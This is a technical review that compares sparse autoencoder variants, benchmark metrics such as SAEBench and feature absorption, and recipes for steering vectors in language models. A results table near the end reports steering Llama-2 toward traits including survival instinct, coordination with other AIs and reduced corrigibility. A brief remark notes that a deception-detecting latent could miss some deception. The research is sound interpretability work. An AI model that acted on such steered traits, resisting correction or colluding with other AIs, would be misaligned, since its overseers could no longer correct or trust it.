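The GPT-4 SAE also shows that the loss-recovered score can make an SAE look better than it is. The SAE scored 98.2 per cent, but with its reconstructions in place, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute. Leo Gao had raised this problem in April, in the forum discussion where Rajamanoharan and colleagues announced the Gated SAE. Neel Nanda, one of the Gated researchers, agreed that zeroing the activation is a poor reference point, but replied that this doesn't change which SAE ranks higher. He is right about two SAEs at the same site, but their ranking doesn't show whether either is good enough to use.

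### JumpReLU and BatchTopK

For JumpReLU, Rajamanoharan and colleagues switched to Gemma 2 9B, a newer Google model, and trained SAEs at the same three kinds of site after layers 9, 20 and 31. Each SAE had about 131,000 latents and was trained on 8 billion tokens, by which point the training curves had flattened. At a given L0, JumpReLU had consistently better fidelity than Gated and matched or slightly outperformed TopK. Taking training efficiency into account as well, the team called JumpReLU "a mild improvement".

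JumpReLU and TopK SAEs have more latents than Gated SAEs that fire on over a tenth of all tokens, and these latents tend to be harder to interpret. They make up less than 0.06 per cent of the dictionary, or at most 79 latents. But 79 latents that each fire on a tenth of tokens would account for about 8 of the fewer than 100 latents active on an average token. The researchers thought it plausible that changing the loss to remove such latents would move JumpReLU's fidelity curve back towards Gated's. If so, JumpReLU's lead over Gated comes partly from allowing these latents.

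BatchTopK first appeared as a forum post on 20 July 2024, a day after JumpReLU. In *BatchTopK*, Bussmann (2024) warned that the result came from a single sweep of settings and might be a fluke. For the December paper, Bussmann and colleagues tested the method on one layer each of GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B, with average L0 set to 16, 32 and 64. It beat TopK on both models. They also checked whether the number of active latents varied between tokens, as BatchTopK allows, and found that it ranged from one to more than 80. Many of the lowest counts came from the marker that opens each text, which carries little information.

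BatchTopK's results against JumpReLU were mixed. BatchTopK had lower squared error at every sparsity on both models, and on GPT-2 small it also degraded the model's predictions less. On Gemma 2 2B, it degraded predictions less only at an L0 of 16, while JumpReLU did better at 32 and 64. The two measures can disagree because squared error weights every direction in the activation equally, while the language model's predictions depend on some directions more than others.

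### Ratings by people and by language models

In the Gated study, raters looked at the texts on which a latent fired and judged whether it had a clear explanation, answering "No", "Maybe" or "Yes". They didn't know which kind of SAE the latent came from. Five people rated 150 latents from Pythia-2.8B and seven rated 192 from Gemma-7B. With the answers scored 0, 1 and 2, Gated latents averaged 0.13 points higher than ReLU latents, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 0 to 0.26. If Gated latents were no easier to interpret, an advantage at least this large would occur about 6 per cent of the time ($p = .060$). Rajamanoharan and colleagues concluded only that the two were comparable.

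Nearly all of the difference came from MLP outputs, where Gated latents scored 0.40 points higher ($p = .003$). The difference was 0.05 points at attention outputs and −0.07 in the residual stream. The MLP result would be worth repeating, since it is too strong to be explained by the number of sites tested. The JumpReLU study included MLP outputs, but it compared Gated SAEs with TopK and JumpReLU SAEs, not with ReLU SAEs.

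In that study, five raters each judged one latent from each of 81 SAEs, which gave 405 ratings, or 135 per variant. Raters gave similar distributions of answers for Gated, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs. But a study of this size could easily miss a moderate difference. If about half the answers for each variant were "Yes", sampling alone could produce a gap of up to about 12 percentage points between two variants.

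The team also ran a much larger automated test, on 1,000 latents from each of 154 SAEs. Gemini Flash, a Google language model, read texts on which a latent fired, wrote an explanation of the latent, and then used the explanation to predict how strongly the latent fired on each token. The average correlation between predicted and real strengths was slightly higher for JumpReLU than for Gated, but the correlation varied far more among latents within each variant than between the two variants. Gemini Flash made its predictions on the same texts it had used to write the explanations, so the test can't show whether an explanation holds for new text. An SAE with random weights scored much lower, though still above zero.

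Gao and colleagues used automated tests too, but compared TopK only with ReLU. For each of 61 classification tasks, such as identifying a text's sentiment, they found the single latent that best predicted the answer, and TopK generally did better. They also used a program to describe each latent by the short token patterns that made it fire. The descriptions of TopK latents covered over 1.5 times as large a share of the cases where the latent fired, with slightly more false alarms. This is reasonable evidence that TopK latents are cleaner than ReLU latents, at least where a token pattern can describe them.

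Bussmann and colleagues expected BatchTopK latents to be about as interpretable as TopK latents because the architectures are so similar. This is plausible, but they did not test interpretability.

### Ease of tuning and cost of training

TopK's clearest practical advantage is that it spares the researcher the search for a penalty coefficient. With ReLU, Gated and JumpReLU SAEs, the coefficient that gives a particular L0 varies between language models. The settings that Bussmann and colleagues used for JumpReLU show the problem:

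| Target L0 | Coefficient for GPT-2 small | Coefficient for Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.004 | 0.02 |
| 32 | 0.0018 | 0.005 |
| 64 | 0.0008 | 0.001 |

The coefficient that gives an L0 of 16 is five times as large on one model as on the other, but the coefficient that gives an L0 of 64 is only 1.25 times as large, so no simple conversion between the models would have worked. Anyone who wants a particular L0 on a new model has to train several SAEs to find the right coefficient.

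Bussmann and colleagues presented this as a major drawback of JumpReLU. However, the JumpReLU paper had already described a way round it. Instead of penalising every active latent equally, one can penalise the distance from a chosen target:

$$\lambda\left(\frac{\|z\|_0}{L_0^{\text{target}}} - 1\right)^2$$

In a test on one site of Gemma 2 9B, SAEs trained this way ended close to their sparsity targets, with about the same fidelity as before. BatchTopK is still simpler because it fixes the average number of active latents exactly on every training batch. But its tuning advantage over JumpReLU is smaller than the BatchTopK paper suggests.

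Choosing L0 also doesn't remove the need to train more than one SAE, because nobody knows the right value beforehand. Gao and colleagues tried a loss that lets a single SAE work at several values of $k$. That SAE did slightly worse than one trained for the specific $k$, so in a forum discussion of the paper they recommended training a separate SAE for each value.

The variants differ modestly in the compute they need for training, and the implementation can matter more than the choice of variant. The Gated SAE's extra 50 per cent of compute applies to the SAE's own training step, so total training time rises by much less when most of it goes on running the language model to produce activations. JumpReLU avoids both the Gated SAE's second decoder pass and TopK's sorting. But the JumpReLU team also found that an approximate sort made TopK much faster and gave similar results. OpenAI wrote special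 code that exploits the small number of active latents, which in theory cuts computation by up to a factor of six.

### Who tuned the competition

Each variant performed best or nearly best in the paper that introduced it. This would happen if every variant improved on the last, but also if every team trained its own method better than the competing methods.

The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights, and the wrong value can worsen any method's results. The Gated team searched for the baseline's best rate only on GELU-1L and tried just two values on the larger models. The JumpReLU team used one rate for every variant, and chose another optimiser setting after finding that it slightly helped JumpReLU. Bussmann and colleagues also used one rate for everything, but it was more than four times the JumpReLU team's, and they trained for 1 billion tokens instead of 8 billion.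 They kept JumpReLU's gradient window at 0.001, a width the JumpReLU team had chosen for rescaled activations, but didn't state whether they rescaled theirs. Some of BatchTopK's lead over JumpReLU could come from these choices.

Gao and colleagues tuned competing methods the most carefully. On GPT-2 small they tried four learning rates for ReLU and three each for Gated and ProLU, combined with five or six penalty strengths. Their finding that Gated clearly beats ReLU is especially useful because of this tuning, and because they had no reason to favour Gated but still got the same result as its inventors. The JumpReLU team's comparison with Gated is also more convincing than usual, because they had invented Gated and knew how to train it, so they are unlikely to have neglected it. They also trained Gated SAEs with a second, modified loss, so the comparison doesn't rest only on the original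 version, which had about 40 per cent dead latents at layer 20.

The comparisons also require similar values of L0. Most of the fidelity results meet this requirement because they are curves across a range of L0 values. For their comparisons at a fixed L0 of 128, Gao and colleagues interpolated the other methods' results, because only TopK could hit that value exactly. Bussmann and colleagues criticised the JumpReLU paper for comparing SAEs with significantly different sparsities. That is a fair concern about the paper's interpretability ratings, which used the SAEs closest to an L0 of 20, 75 and 150, but not about its fidelity curves.

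None of the four papers gives error bars from retraining with different seeds. The omission hardly matters for Gated against ReLU, because the gap is large and appeared in several language models and at two laboratories. It matters much more for JumpReLU against TopK, because the JumpReLU paper found at most a slight difference and reported results for only one language model. The JumpReLU team mentioned similar preliminary results on Pythia models and asked others to try to replicate the findings elsewhere.

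Public discussion caught some problems that the teams had missed. The Gated researchers had turned a blog post into a paper in a two-week sprint. Within days of their announcement, Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, pointed out that their formula for measuring shrinkage was wrong. They corrected it, and the conclusion held. Gao asked for the dictionary sizes, which the first version had left out. The revised paper included them, along with the full results for each SAE, which readers can use to spot the dead baseline latents.

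### Parallel discovery and rapid succession

Three groups were working on nearly the same idea in the spring of 2024. *ProLU* (2024), a forum post by Glen Taggart, appeared on 23 April, two days before the Gated announcement. It proposed a thresholded activation function and reported a better sparsity-fidelity curve than two kinds of ReLU SAE. TopK co-author Jeff Wu replied to Taggart that OpenAI had been working on very similar things at the same time (*All of wuthejeff's Comments + Replies*).

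Judged strictly as a method, ProLU was redundant. Gao and colleagues found that it reconstructed less well than Gated or TopK, and that one version never reached an L0 above 25 even with a weak penalty. The JumpReLU team left ProLU out of their comparison because of this result. But the Gated researchers thanked Taggart because learning that a similar method had worked for someone else made them more confident in their own results. Their paper was written in a hurry and had no repeat runs over seeds, so this evidence was useful, and it took one person's project to produce.

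Other overlaps arose among researchers who worked together. In April, the Gated researchers called their method their team's preferred way to train SAEs and hoped that others would adopt it. Less than three months later, most of them published JumpReLU and reported that it did better. Nanda also supervised Bussmann's work on BatchTopK in MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety researchers. The idea behind BatchTopK was already public in the TopK paper.

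A team that replaces its own method so quickly wastes little of its own effort, because it keeps the code, the baselines and what it has learned about training. Outsiders lose more, because they may adopt a method just before its inventors move on. The delay before formal publication makes this worse. The conference version of the Gated paper, *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, came out at NeurIPS 2024, months after JumpReLU overtook it. Bussmann and colleagues presented BatchTopK at a workshop of the same conference and compared it with JumpReLU and TopK but not with Gated.

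## Independent comparisons of SAE variants

Anthropic's interpretability team, which invented neither TopK nor Gated SAEs, compared both with standard ReLU SAEs in June 2024. The team presented that month's results as preliminary, like those a colleague might share at a lab meeting. It found that TopK latents that fire very often tend to be harder to interpret, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues later confirmed this for JumpReLU latents.

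Two months later the team tested whether the new variants' latents are easier to understand, which the inventors' papers had left open. A variant might reach a lower L0 only because its training targets L0 more directly. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes two tests, both with the language model Claude as judge. The contrastive test uses pairs of sentences that are as similar as possible, except that only one involves a certain concept, such as sarcasm or photosynthesis. Claude reads other texts that activate a latent, then guesses which sentence of the pair activates it. If a "flower" latent fires for one kind of flower but not another, Claude will often guess wrong. In the sort test, Claude sees the texts that most strongly activate each of two latents and decides which latent a further text belongs to. Random guessing would score 50 per cent on either test.

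A team at Anthropic trained six SAE designs on a medium-sized model, using its own training settings instead of the inventors'. At a given reconstruction error, the newer designs all beat the standard SAE but scored about the same as each other. The team concluded that the tests probably couldn't detect such small differences, and that ease of use or robustness at larger scales might be better reasons to choose a design.

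A third laboratory confirmed that the newer designs beat ReLU, and it found a gain in interpretability that the human raters in the Gated study had not clearly seen. But the team had chosen its metrics from a larger set by keeping those that improved when the training loss improved. That makes sense if a lower loss means better latents, but if the loss rewards something undesirable, this selection would tend to discard any metric that could reveal the problem.

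### What SAEBench measures

SAEBench tests for more kinds of failure. Karvonen and colleagues trained seven kinds of SAE for it: ReLU, Gated, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka and P-anneal, which gradually moves from the L1 penalty to one closer to a count of active latents. They used dictionaries of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents, on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and of Pythia-160M. They trained each combination at six target sparsities, from an L0 of 20 to 640, for a total of 252 SAEs.

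The team trained every SAE on the same 500 million tokens, in the same order and with the same learning rate. A shared learning rate can still suit one design better than another, but the team rescaled the activations as JumpReLU's inventors did, which removes one of the doubts about the comparison in the BatchTopK paper.

The benchmark isn't fully independent of the variants it ranks. Nanda and Karvonen co-wrote it, and Nanda had helped develop four of the variants, while Karvonen had worked on P-anneal and Matryoshka.

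Three of the eight metrics, including loss recovered and automated interpretability, resemble tests in the inventors' papers. For automated interpretability, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, writes an explanation of each latent and then predicts which of 14 test texts will activate it. Ten of the 14 are random texts, so a judge that always answered "no" would usually be right about 71 per cent of the time.

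The third is sparse probing, which tests whether a concept has its own latent, similar to the test Gao and colleagues used for TopK. For each of 35 classification tasks, the researchers find the latent whose average activation differs most between positive and negative examples, then train a linear probe on that latent alone. The feature absorption metric tests whether a latent that seems to track a concept fails to activate on some examples of it.

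The other four metrics measure the effect of changing latents. For RAVEL, the researchers copy selected latent strengths from the token "Tokyo" to the token "Paris". Ideally, the model then places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the city's language. The score averages how well the edit changes the intended attribute and how well it preserves the others.

For unlearning, the researchers select latents that fire often on text about dangerous biology but rarely on Wikipedia articles, and set those latents to negative values whenever they fire. The score depends on how far the model's accuracy on dangerous-biology questions falls while accuracy on unrelated subjects stays above 99 per cent.

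Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts from a deliberately biased classifier. The researchers train it to tell professors from nurses using biographies in which every professor is male and every nurse is female, so it learns to rely partly on gender. They then set the latents most closely tied to gender to zero (20 of them in the main results) and test the classifier on balanced data. The score is

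$$\frac{A_{\text{abl}} - A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{base}}}$$

where $A_{\text{base}}$ is the accuracy before the change, $A_{\text{abl}}$ the accuracy after it, and $A_{\text{oracle}}$ the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on profession. If the change raised accuracy from 60 to 75 per cent and the directly trained classifier reached 90, the score would be 0.5.

Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) extends this idea to several classes. The researchers train one probe per class, zero out the latents most relevant to one class, and compare how much accuracy that class's probe loses with how much the others lose. If the targeted probe lost 20 percentage points and the others lost 3 on average, the score would be 0.17.

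A 2026 audit found SCR and TPP unreliable, so results on those two metrics deserve less weight. The scores compare SAEs only with each other, and simpler methods outperform SAEs on several of the tasks.

### How the rankings change with the metric

On Gemma-2-2B with 65,000 latents and an L0 below 100, the variants differ clearly in fidelity. BatchTopK has the highest, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, P-anneal and ReLU. Between an L0 of 100 and 500, most of the differences shrink, and only P-anneal and ReLU remain clearly behind. In that range, there is little reason to choose among the other five based on fidelity.

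The larger gaps in the inventors' papers also appear here, with ReLU again last, but the smaller ones are less consistent. JumpReLU matched or slightly beat TopK in the JumpReLU paper, whereas TopK is ahead at low L0 in SAEBench. The JumpReLU paper used a larger model, twice as many latents and 16 times as many training tokens, and any of these could explain the difference. Because the order changes between two reasonable set-ups, these results are a weak reason to prefer either variant.

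An SAE variant with better fidelity can score worse on other metrics. For example, Gated beats P-anneal on loss recovered, but P-anneal consistently does better on absorption. ReLU trails on five of the eight metrics: loss recovered, absorption, RAVEL, SCR and TPP. Yet the ReLU SAEs with 65,000 latents and an L0 above 200 have the best sparse-probing scores. This lead probably means little, because all the sparse-probing scores fall within a narrow range and the metric is noisy. ReLU is also competitive on unlearning, but only one of the existing sets of test questions was usable for that metric, because Gemma-2-2B has too little of the knowledge that the others test.

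The best sparsity also varies by task. SAEs tend to score best on RAVEL and TPP with an L0 above 400, while people often find sparser SAEs easier to interpret. Scores on SCR and sparse probing sometimes peak in between. Karvonen and colleagues suggest an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise. They also recommend comparing variants over a range of sparsities, since a variant tested at a single L0 could outscore another on TPP just because it is less sparse.

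*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) identifies a further weakness of automated interpretability by looking at how much each latent contributes. Across the SAEs examined, the ten latents that fire most often account for a median of 7.8 per cent of the total latent strength on an input, and over 30 per cent in some SAEs. The latents that contribute most are also systematically less interpretable and more redundant. SAEBench samples 1,000 latents per SAE, so ten latents out of 65,000 will usually have almost no effect on the score. Two variants with the same score could therefore differ a lot in the latents that contribute most.

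### Feature absorption

In an SAE trained on layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B, one latent appears to detect words beginning with S but doesn't fire on "short". In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found that another latent, which fires on "short" and its variants, replaces it there. That latent is only about a fifth as aligned with the "starts with S" direction as the main latent, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of that direction to the reconstruction.

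To check that this affects the model's behaviour, the researchers had the model spell out the first letter of "short". Switching off the "short" latent had a far larger effect than switching off any other. After they removed the "starts with S" component from the latent's direction, switching the latent off no longer had a significant effect, so the specific latent had *absorbed* the general concept.

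Absorption happens because training rewards sparsity. Let $p$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $c$ the direction for the other information about the word "short", where $p$ and $c$ are perpendicular unit vectors. The activation on "short" is $p + c$. An SAE with separate latents for $p$ and $c$ needs both to reconstruct this activation. If the "short" latent points along $p + c$ instead, it can reconstruct the activation alone, provided the "starts with S" latent stays off. The reconstruction is perfect either way, but absorption lowers L0 from 2 to 1. It also lowers the L1 penalty, because the sum of the latents' strengths falls from 2 to about 1.41 when every direction must have length one.

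This can happen whenever one concept implies another, as "pig" implies "mammal". Chanin and colleagues demonstrated it on synthetic data with four known features. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but when one feature could appear only with another, it learned a general latent that stayed inactive whenever the specific one was active.

Gated, TopK, JumpReLU and BatchTopK don't remove this incentive, because they all aim to reconstruct activations with few latents. TopK has no sparsity penalty, but absorption frees one of its $k$ places for another latent, which can then reduce the error. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of publicly released ones, though most of these were JumpReLU SAEs. Absorption was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. In safety work, a latent might appear to detect deception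 but miss certain kinds of it, and looking at the texts where it fires most strongly wouldn't reveal the gap.

SAEBench modifies the original absorption metric, which switches latents off and checks how the model's answer changes. That method stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B because the model has by then copied the first letter to a later token. The new version uses a linear probe to find the first-letter direction, then measures what share of the activation along that direction comes from latents other than the main ones. If the main latents supply 3 units and the others supply 1, the score for that word is 0.25. The new version also captures partial absorption, in which the main latent still fires but too weakly.

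### How Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, changed the loss so that absorption no longer comes free. They put the latents in a fixed order and trained several nested dictionaries at once, like the Russian dolls that give the method its name. In their main experiment, the first 2,048 latents must reconstruct the activation on their own, and so must the first 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and finally all 65,536. Leaving out the usual auxiliary term for dead latents, the loss is

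$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \|x - \hat{x}_m\|_2^2$$

where $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents and $\mathcal{M}$ is the list of sizes.

Suppose the "starts with S" latent is among the first 2,048 and the "short" latent comes later. If the general latent does not fire on "short", the smallest dictionary cannot reconstruct any of $p + c$, and its squared error is 2. If the general latent fires, only $c$ is missing and the error is 1. The later latent can then supply only $c$, and the full dictionary still reconstructs the activation perfectly. Using two latents instead of one now lowers the loss. The nested dictionaries also push general concepts towards the front, since a small dictionary does best with latents that are useful on many inputs. But if both latents are among the first 2,048, every term of the loss includes both, and nothing discourages absorption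 between them.

The comparison with BatchTopK is unusually clean. The Matryoshka SAEs use BatchTopK to select active latents, and the team trained them on the same data and with the same settings as SAEBench's baselines, so the nested loss is the main difference between the two. At an average L0 of 40 on Gemma-2-2B, Bussmann and colleagues report:

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
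| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance in activations explained | 72% | 70% |

Training took about 50 per cent longer with five nested dictionaries. Reconstruction was slightly worse, but substituting the SAE's output into the language model harmed its predictions about as little as other variants did, especially at higher L0. Automated interpretability scores were comparable to BatchTopK's.

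First letters are a narrow test, and the team designed Matryoshka specifically to reduce absorption, so the other metrics matter more. In SAEBench, Matryoshka leads on absorption, sparse probing, RAVEL, SCR and TPP at the usual sparsities (an L0 of roughly 40 to 200), but it often loses its lead above 200. It has no reported lead on unlearning, the metric closest to a practical use of SAEs.

### Larger dictionaries and smaller models

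Matryoshka's advantage grows with the size of the dictionary. Going from 4,000 to 65,000 latents improved loss recovered and automated interpretability for every variant, but absorption got worse for all of them, though only slightly for Matryoshka. SCR scores fell for most variants and generally rose for Matryoshka. (ReLU's SCR score also rose between 16,000 and 65,000 latents, but from a very low level.)

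Karvonen and colleagues repeated the test with between 5 and 500 latents set to zero, because 20 latents are a smaller fraction of a larger dictionary, which could have explained the fall in SCR. The larger dictionaries of most variants still did worse. They think that larger dictionaries split general concepts across so many latents that no small group captures a whole concept. Google's public Gemma Scope SAEs, which have up to a million latents, show the same decline in absorption, SCR and TPP scores as they get wider. Matryoshka matters most to people who want very large dictionaries, since they would otherwise have to give up reliable general latents to get finer detail.

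On Pythia-160M, fidelity followed the same pattern as on Gemma-2-2B, but Matryoshka's advantage on SCR disappeared, and the results for TPP, sparse probing and absorption also looked substantially different. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that such a small model represents professions, spelling and demographics too weakly for these metrics to work. This is plausible, but Matryoshka may instead help only with some models. The seven-way comparison covers just these two models, so its case for Matryoshka rests mainly on one layer of Gemma-2-2B. Testing the variants on a larger model would help decide between the two explanations.

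*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that Matryoshka training doesn't guarantee that the same useful latents will reappear in another training run or at a different sparsity level.

### Whether Matryoshka is a different kind of variant

Matryoshka is a small variant in terms of code. It keeps BatchTopK's encoder and the linear decoder, and adds a short loop to compute the nested losses. P-anneal and JumpReLU also changed the loss, but they were trying to better achieve the same goal of the most accurate reconstruction with the fewest active latents. Matryoshka's loss penalises some solutions that do well on that goal, such as an SAE with absorption that has perfect reconstruction and a very low L0.

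This difference in aim fits the results. Karvonen and colleagues repeatedly found that Matryoshka behaved unlike all the other variants, whereas Anthropic's tests showed little difference among the newer designs. The difference in aim also explains why the sparsity-fidelity curve is a poor way to judge Matryoshka, since an SAE that keeps its general latents intact would be expected to lose a little fidelity. A researcher who looked only at that curve would have ranked Matryoshka fifth out of seven at low L0 and probably dropped it.

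The distinction isn't absolute, because Matryoshka still depends on sparsity and reconstruction and borrows its selection rule from BatchTopK, an earlier variant. BatchTopK would therefore count as useful to later work, even if its lead over TopK had no practical value. The more important difference may be where the idea for Matryoshka came from. In September 2024, Chanin and colleagues described a specific failure called absorption, showed what caused it and provided a way to measure it. The first Matryoshka results followed in December. The absorption paper proposed no new SAE, but it gave the designers of the next one something to improve other than the fidelity curve.

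## Steering vectors: the recipes and how they compare

Steering recipes differ in how researchers obtain the vector $v$ and in the layer, token positions and strength at which they add it. All of these are easy to change, which helps explain why there are so many variants. But steering variants are easier to judge than SAE variants because anyone can check whether the steered text shows the intended behaviour.

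### Vectors computed from activations

Activation addition, the 2023 method of Alexander Turner and colleagues, needs only two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". The vector is the difference between their activations at one layer:

$$v = x^+ - x^-$$

Any two prompts also differ in ways that have nothing to do with the trait. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models*, note that the method works inconsistently across behaviours and prompts. Contrastive activation addition (CAA), from Nina Rimsky and colleagues, reduces the noise by averaging over hundreds of pairs:

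$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i^+ - x_i^-)$$

Both prompts in a CAA pair contain the same multiple-choice question but end with different answer letters, and researchers read the activations at the letter. CAA averages the differences between paired activations, which equals the difference between the averages, so it is difference in means applied to these pairs. Activation addition is the same calculation with one pair ($n = 1$).

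Other recipes keep the examples and change the calculation. Principal component analysis finds the direction along which a set of points varies most. Representation engineering (RepE), from Andy Zou and colleagues, applies it to the paired differences $\delta_i = x_i^+ - x_i^-$, whose average is $\bar\delta$:

$$v = \arg\max_{\|v\|=1} \sum_i \big(v \cdot (\delta_i - \bar\delta)\big)^2$$

Some versions use the activations instead of their differences, and others pair the examples at random. Inference-time intervention (ITI), from Kenneth Li and colleagues, uses the weights of a linear probe as the vector and sets its length to the standard deviation of the activations in that direction.

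The difficulty with SAE latents is choosing the right one, which researchers often do from an automatically written description. They can then add its direction like any other vector, or *clamp* the latent, fixing its strength at a chosen value regardless of the input.

### Vectors trained on the model's output

Cao and colleagues found a weakness in reading activations at an answer letter. In one CAA example, a user suggests keeping quiet about a find of buried gold, and answer (A) is to claim it secretly. When the researchers appended "(A)", added the wealth-seeking vector and let Llama 2 continue, it recommended honesty. The activation at the letter evidently didn't represent the behaviour the letter stood for.

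Their alternative, bi-directional preference optimization (BiPO), trains the vector by gradient descent to make whole responses more or less likely. For a question $q$, let $r_T$ be a response with the target behaviour and $r_O$ one with the opposite behaviour. Writing $p_v$ for the model's probabilities when $v$ is added, the loss is

$$-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(d\beta\log\frac{p_{dv}(r_T\mid q)}{p(r_T\mid q)} - d\beta\log\frac{p_{dv}(r_O\mid q)}{p(r_O\mid q)}\right)\right]$$

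The function $\sigma$ maps any number to between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how far the steered model may move from the original. The sign $d$ is randomly set to 1 or −1, so training makes $v$ promote the target behaviour and $-v$ promote the opposite. With $\beta = 0.1$, a vector that doubled the probability of $r_T$ and halved that of $r_O$ would lower the loss from 0.69 to 0.63.

ReFT-r1 trains one vector to detect a concept and to steer towards it. Each token's detection score is the dot product of its activation with the vector, or zero if that is negative. During training, the average of the $k$ highest scores in a text sets the steering strength. The loss falls as responses that contain the concept become more likely, and it penalises the scores outside the top $k$.

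RePS, short for reference-free preference steering, modifies BiPO by removing the comparison with the original model. If $y^c$ is a response containing the concept and $y$ an ordinary response, training raises

$$\Delta^+ = \frac{\beta^+}{|y^c|}\log p_v(y^c\mid q) - \frac{1}{|y|}\log p_v(y\mid q)$$

Dividing by the lengths $|y^c|$ and $|y|$ stops longer responses from counting for more. The weight $\beta^+$ is larger when the original model assigns $y^c$ a much lower probability than $y$, and is never below 1. A second term trains the same vector for suppression by removing its direction from the activations and rewarding the ordinary response.

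| Recipe | What it changes relative to difference in means |
|---|---|
| Activation addition | Data (a single pair) |
| CAA | Data and token position (question pairs, read at the answer letter) |
| RepE | Estimator (direction of greatest variance) and vector length |
| ITI | Estimator (probe weights) and vector length; originally also the location, as it steered selected attention heads |
| SAE latent | Data (no labels) and estimator (a decoder direction) |
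| BiPO | Data (full responses) and estimator (training on the output) |
| ReFT-r1 | Estimator, and strength during training |
| RePS | Data, estimator, and strength during training |

None of the recipes dictates a layer. Researchers usually try several and settle on one near the middle of the model.

### When the recipes agree and when they part

Suppose the first coordinate of an activation represents the trait and the second represents the topic of the text. The positive examples are $(2,3)$ and $(2,-3)$, and the negative ones are $(0,3)$ and $(0,-3)$. The positives average $(2,0)$ and the negatives $(0,0)$, so difference in means gives the steering vector $(2,0)$, and adding it changes only the trait.

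The pooled points have mean $(1,0)$. Around that mean, their variance is 1 along the first coordinate and 9 along the second, so the top principal component is $(0,1)$. This direction is at right angles to the trait, so adding it would change only the topic.

Taking principal components of the differences doesn't reliably help. If we pair each positive with the negative on the same topic, both differences are $(2,0)$, so they don't vary and there is no top component. Pairing across topics gives $(2,6)$ and $(2,-6)$, which vary only along the topic. If we reverse the subtraction for one same-topic pair, the differences are $(2,0)$ and $(-2,0)$, and the top component is $(1,0)$, as desired. The result therefore depends on how we pair and order the examples, while the difference in means doesn't depend on the pairing.

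*A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (Im and Li, 2025) shows that when a probe is trained by gradient descent from zero weights, the first step points exactly along the difference in means. Later steps can move away from it. For example, let the positives be $(5,3)$ and $(-1,-3)$ and the negatives $(3,3)$ and $(-3,-3)$. The difference in means is again $(2,0)$, but the probe that separates the groups by the widest margin points along $(1,-1)$. Subtracting the second coordinate helps *read* the trait because it cancels variation that both groups share. But steering with $(1,-1)$ also lowers the second coordinate, which the trait doesn't involve.

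### The argument for difference in means

Im and Li also give a theoretical argument for difference in means. They define a good steering vector as one that moves each negative activation as close as possible to its positive partner, on average:

$$\min_v\ \mathbb{E}\,\|x^+ - x^- - v\|^2$$

Setting the gradient to zero gives $v = \mathbb{E}[x^+ - x^-]$. The theorem requires only that the averages are finite, but the result follows mostly from the choice of squared error as the objective, since a mean always minimises squared error. Like the squared error in SAE training, the objective weights every direction of the activation equally. It also does not measure the effect of adding the vector to an activation that is already positive.

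The experiments are therefore more informative. Im and Li compared the recipes on Llama-2-7B-Chat, reading and adding every vector in the residual stream at layer 13. They used separate validation questions to choose a multiplier between 0.5 and 3 for each vector. The table gives the percentage of two-option test questions on which the steered model chose the target behaviour.

| Behaviour | Difference in means | Principal component of differences | Probe weights |
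|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination with other AIs | 74 | 48 | 52 |
| Corrigibility (accepting correction) | 90 | 68 | 82 |
| One-box tendency (in a decision puzzle) | 64 | 48 | 50 |
| Refusal | 90 | 64 | 80 |
| Self-awareness | 80 | 32 | 36 |
| Survival instinct | 64 | 58 | 44 |
| Wealth seeking | 62 | 56 | 54 |
| Average | 74.9 | 53.4 | 56.9 |

Every individual figure is an even percentage, as it would be with 50 test questions. With so few questions, sampling could shift a score by about 14 points either way, so the six-point lead for difference in means on wealth seeking is weak evidence by itself. But the method did best on all seven behaviours and was 18 points ahead on average. Subtracting its vector also had the largest effect in the opposite direction.

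The case against probe weights is weaker than it appears from the table. Im and Li observed that the probe's vector pointed in a similar direction to the difference in means but was much shorter. They tried the same range of multipliers for every recipe, so the probe may have lost because it steered too weakly, not because its direction was poor. They also used GPT-4 to rate written answers, and compared the ratings after adding each vector with those after subtracting it. Difference in means had the largest effect on four behaviours and the probe on three. The probe's average effect was larger (1.65 points against 1.09), mainly because of a 7.58-point change on corrigibility. The study gives good reason to avoid these principal-component recipes, but it doesn't settle whether difference in means or the probe gives the better direction.

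### AxBench

Im and Li left out prompting, fine-tuning and SAEs. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) included all three in *AxBench*, a much larger comparison on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, at two layers of each. For each layer, they took 500 concepts from Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues SAE latents and their descriptions. GPT-4o-mini wrote responses containing each concept, and the Gemma models wrote ordinary responses. Each method that needed training data had 144 examples per concept.

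The benchmark has two parts. *Concept detection* tests whether a method can tell texts with a concept from texts without it, including difficult cases that use a related word in another sense. The score is the probability that the method ranks a random text with the concept above a random text without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

*Steering* tests whether the model can work the concept into its answers to general instructions. GPT-4o-mini gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 for containing the concept ($c$), following the instruction ($i$) and fluency ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

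$$\frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

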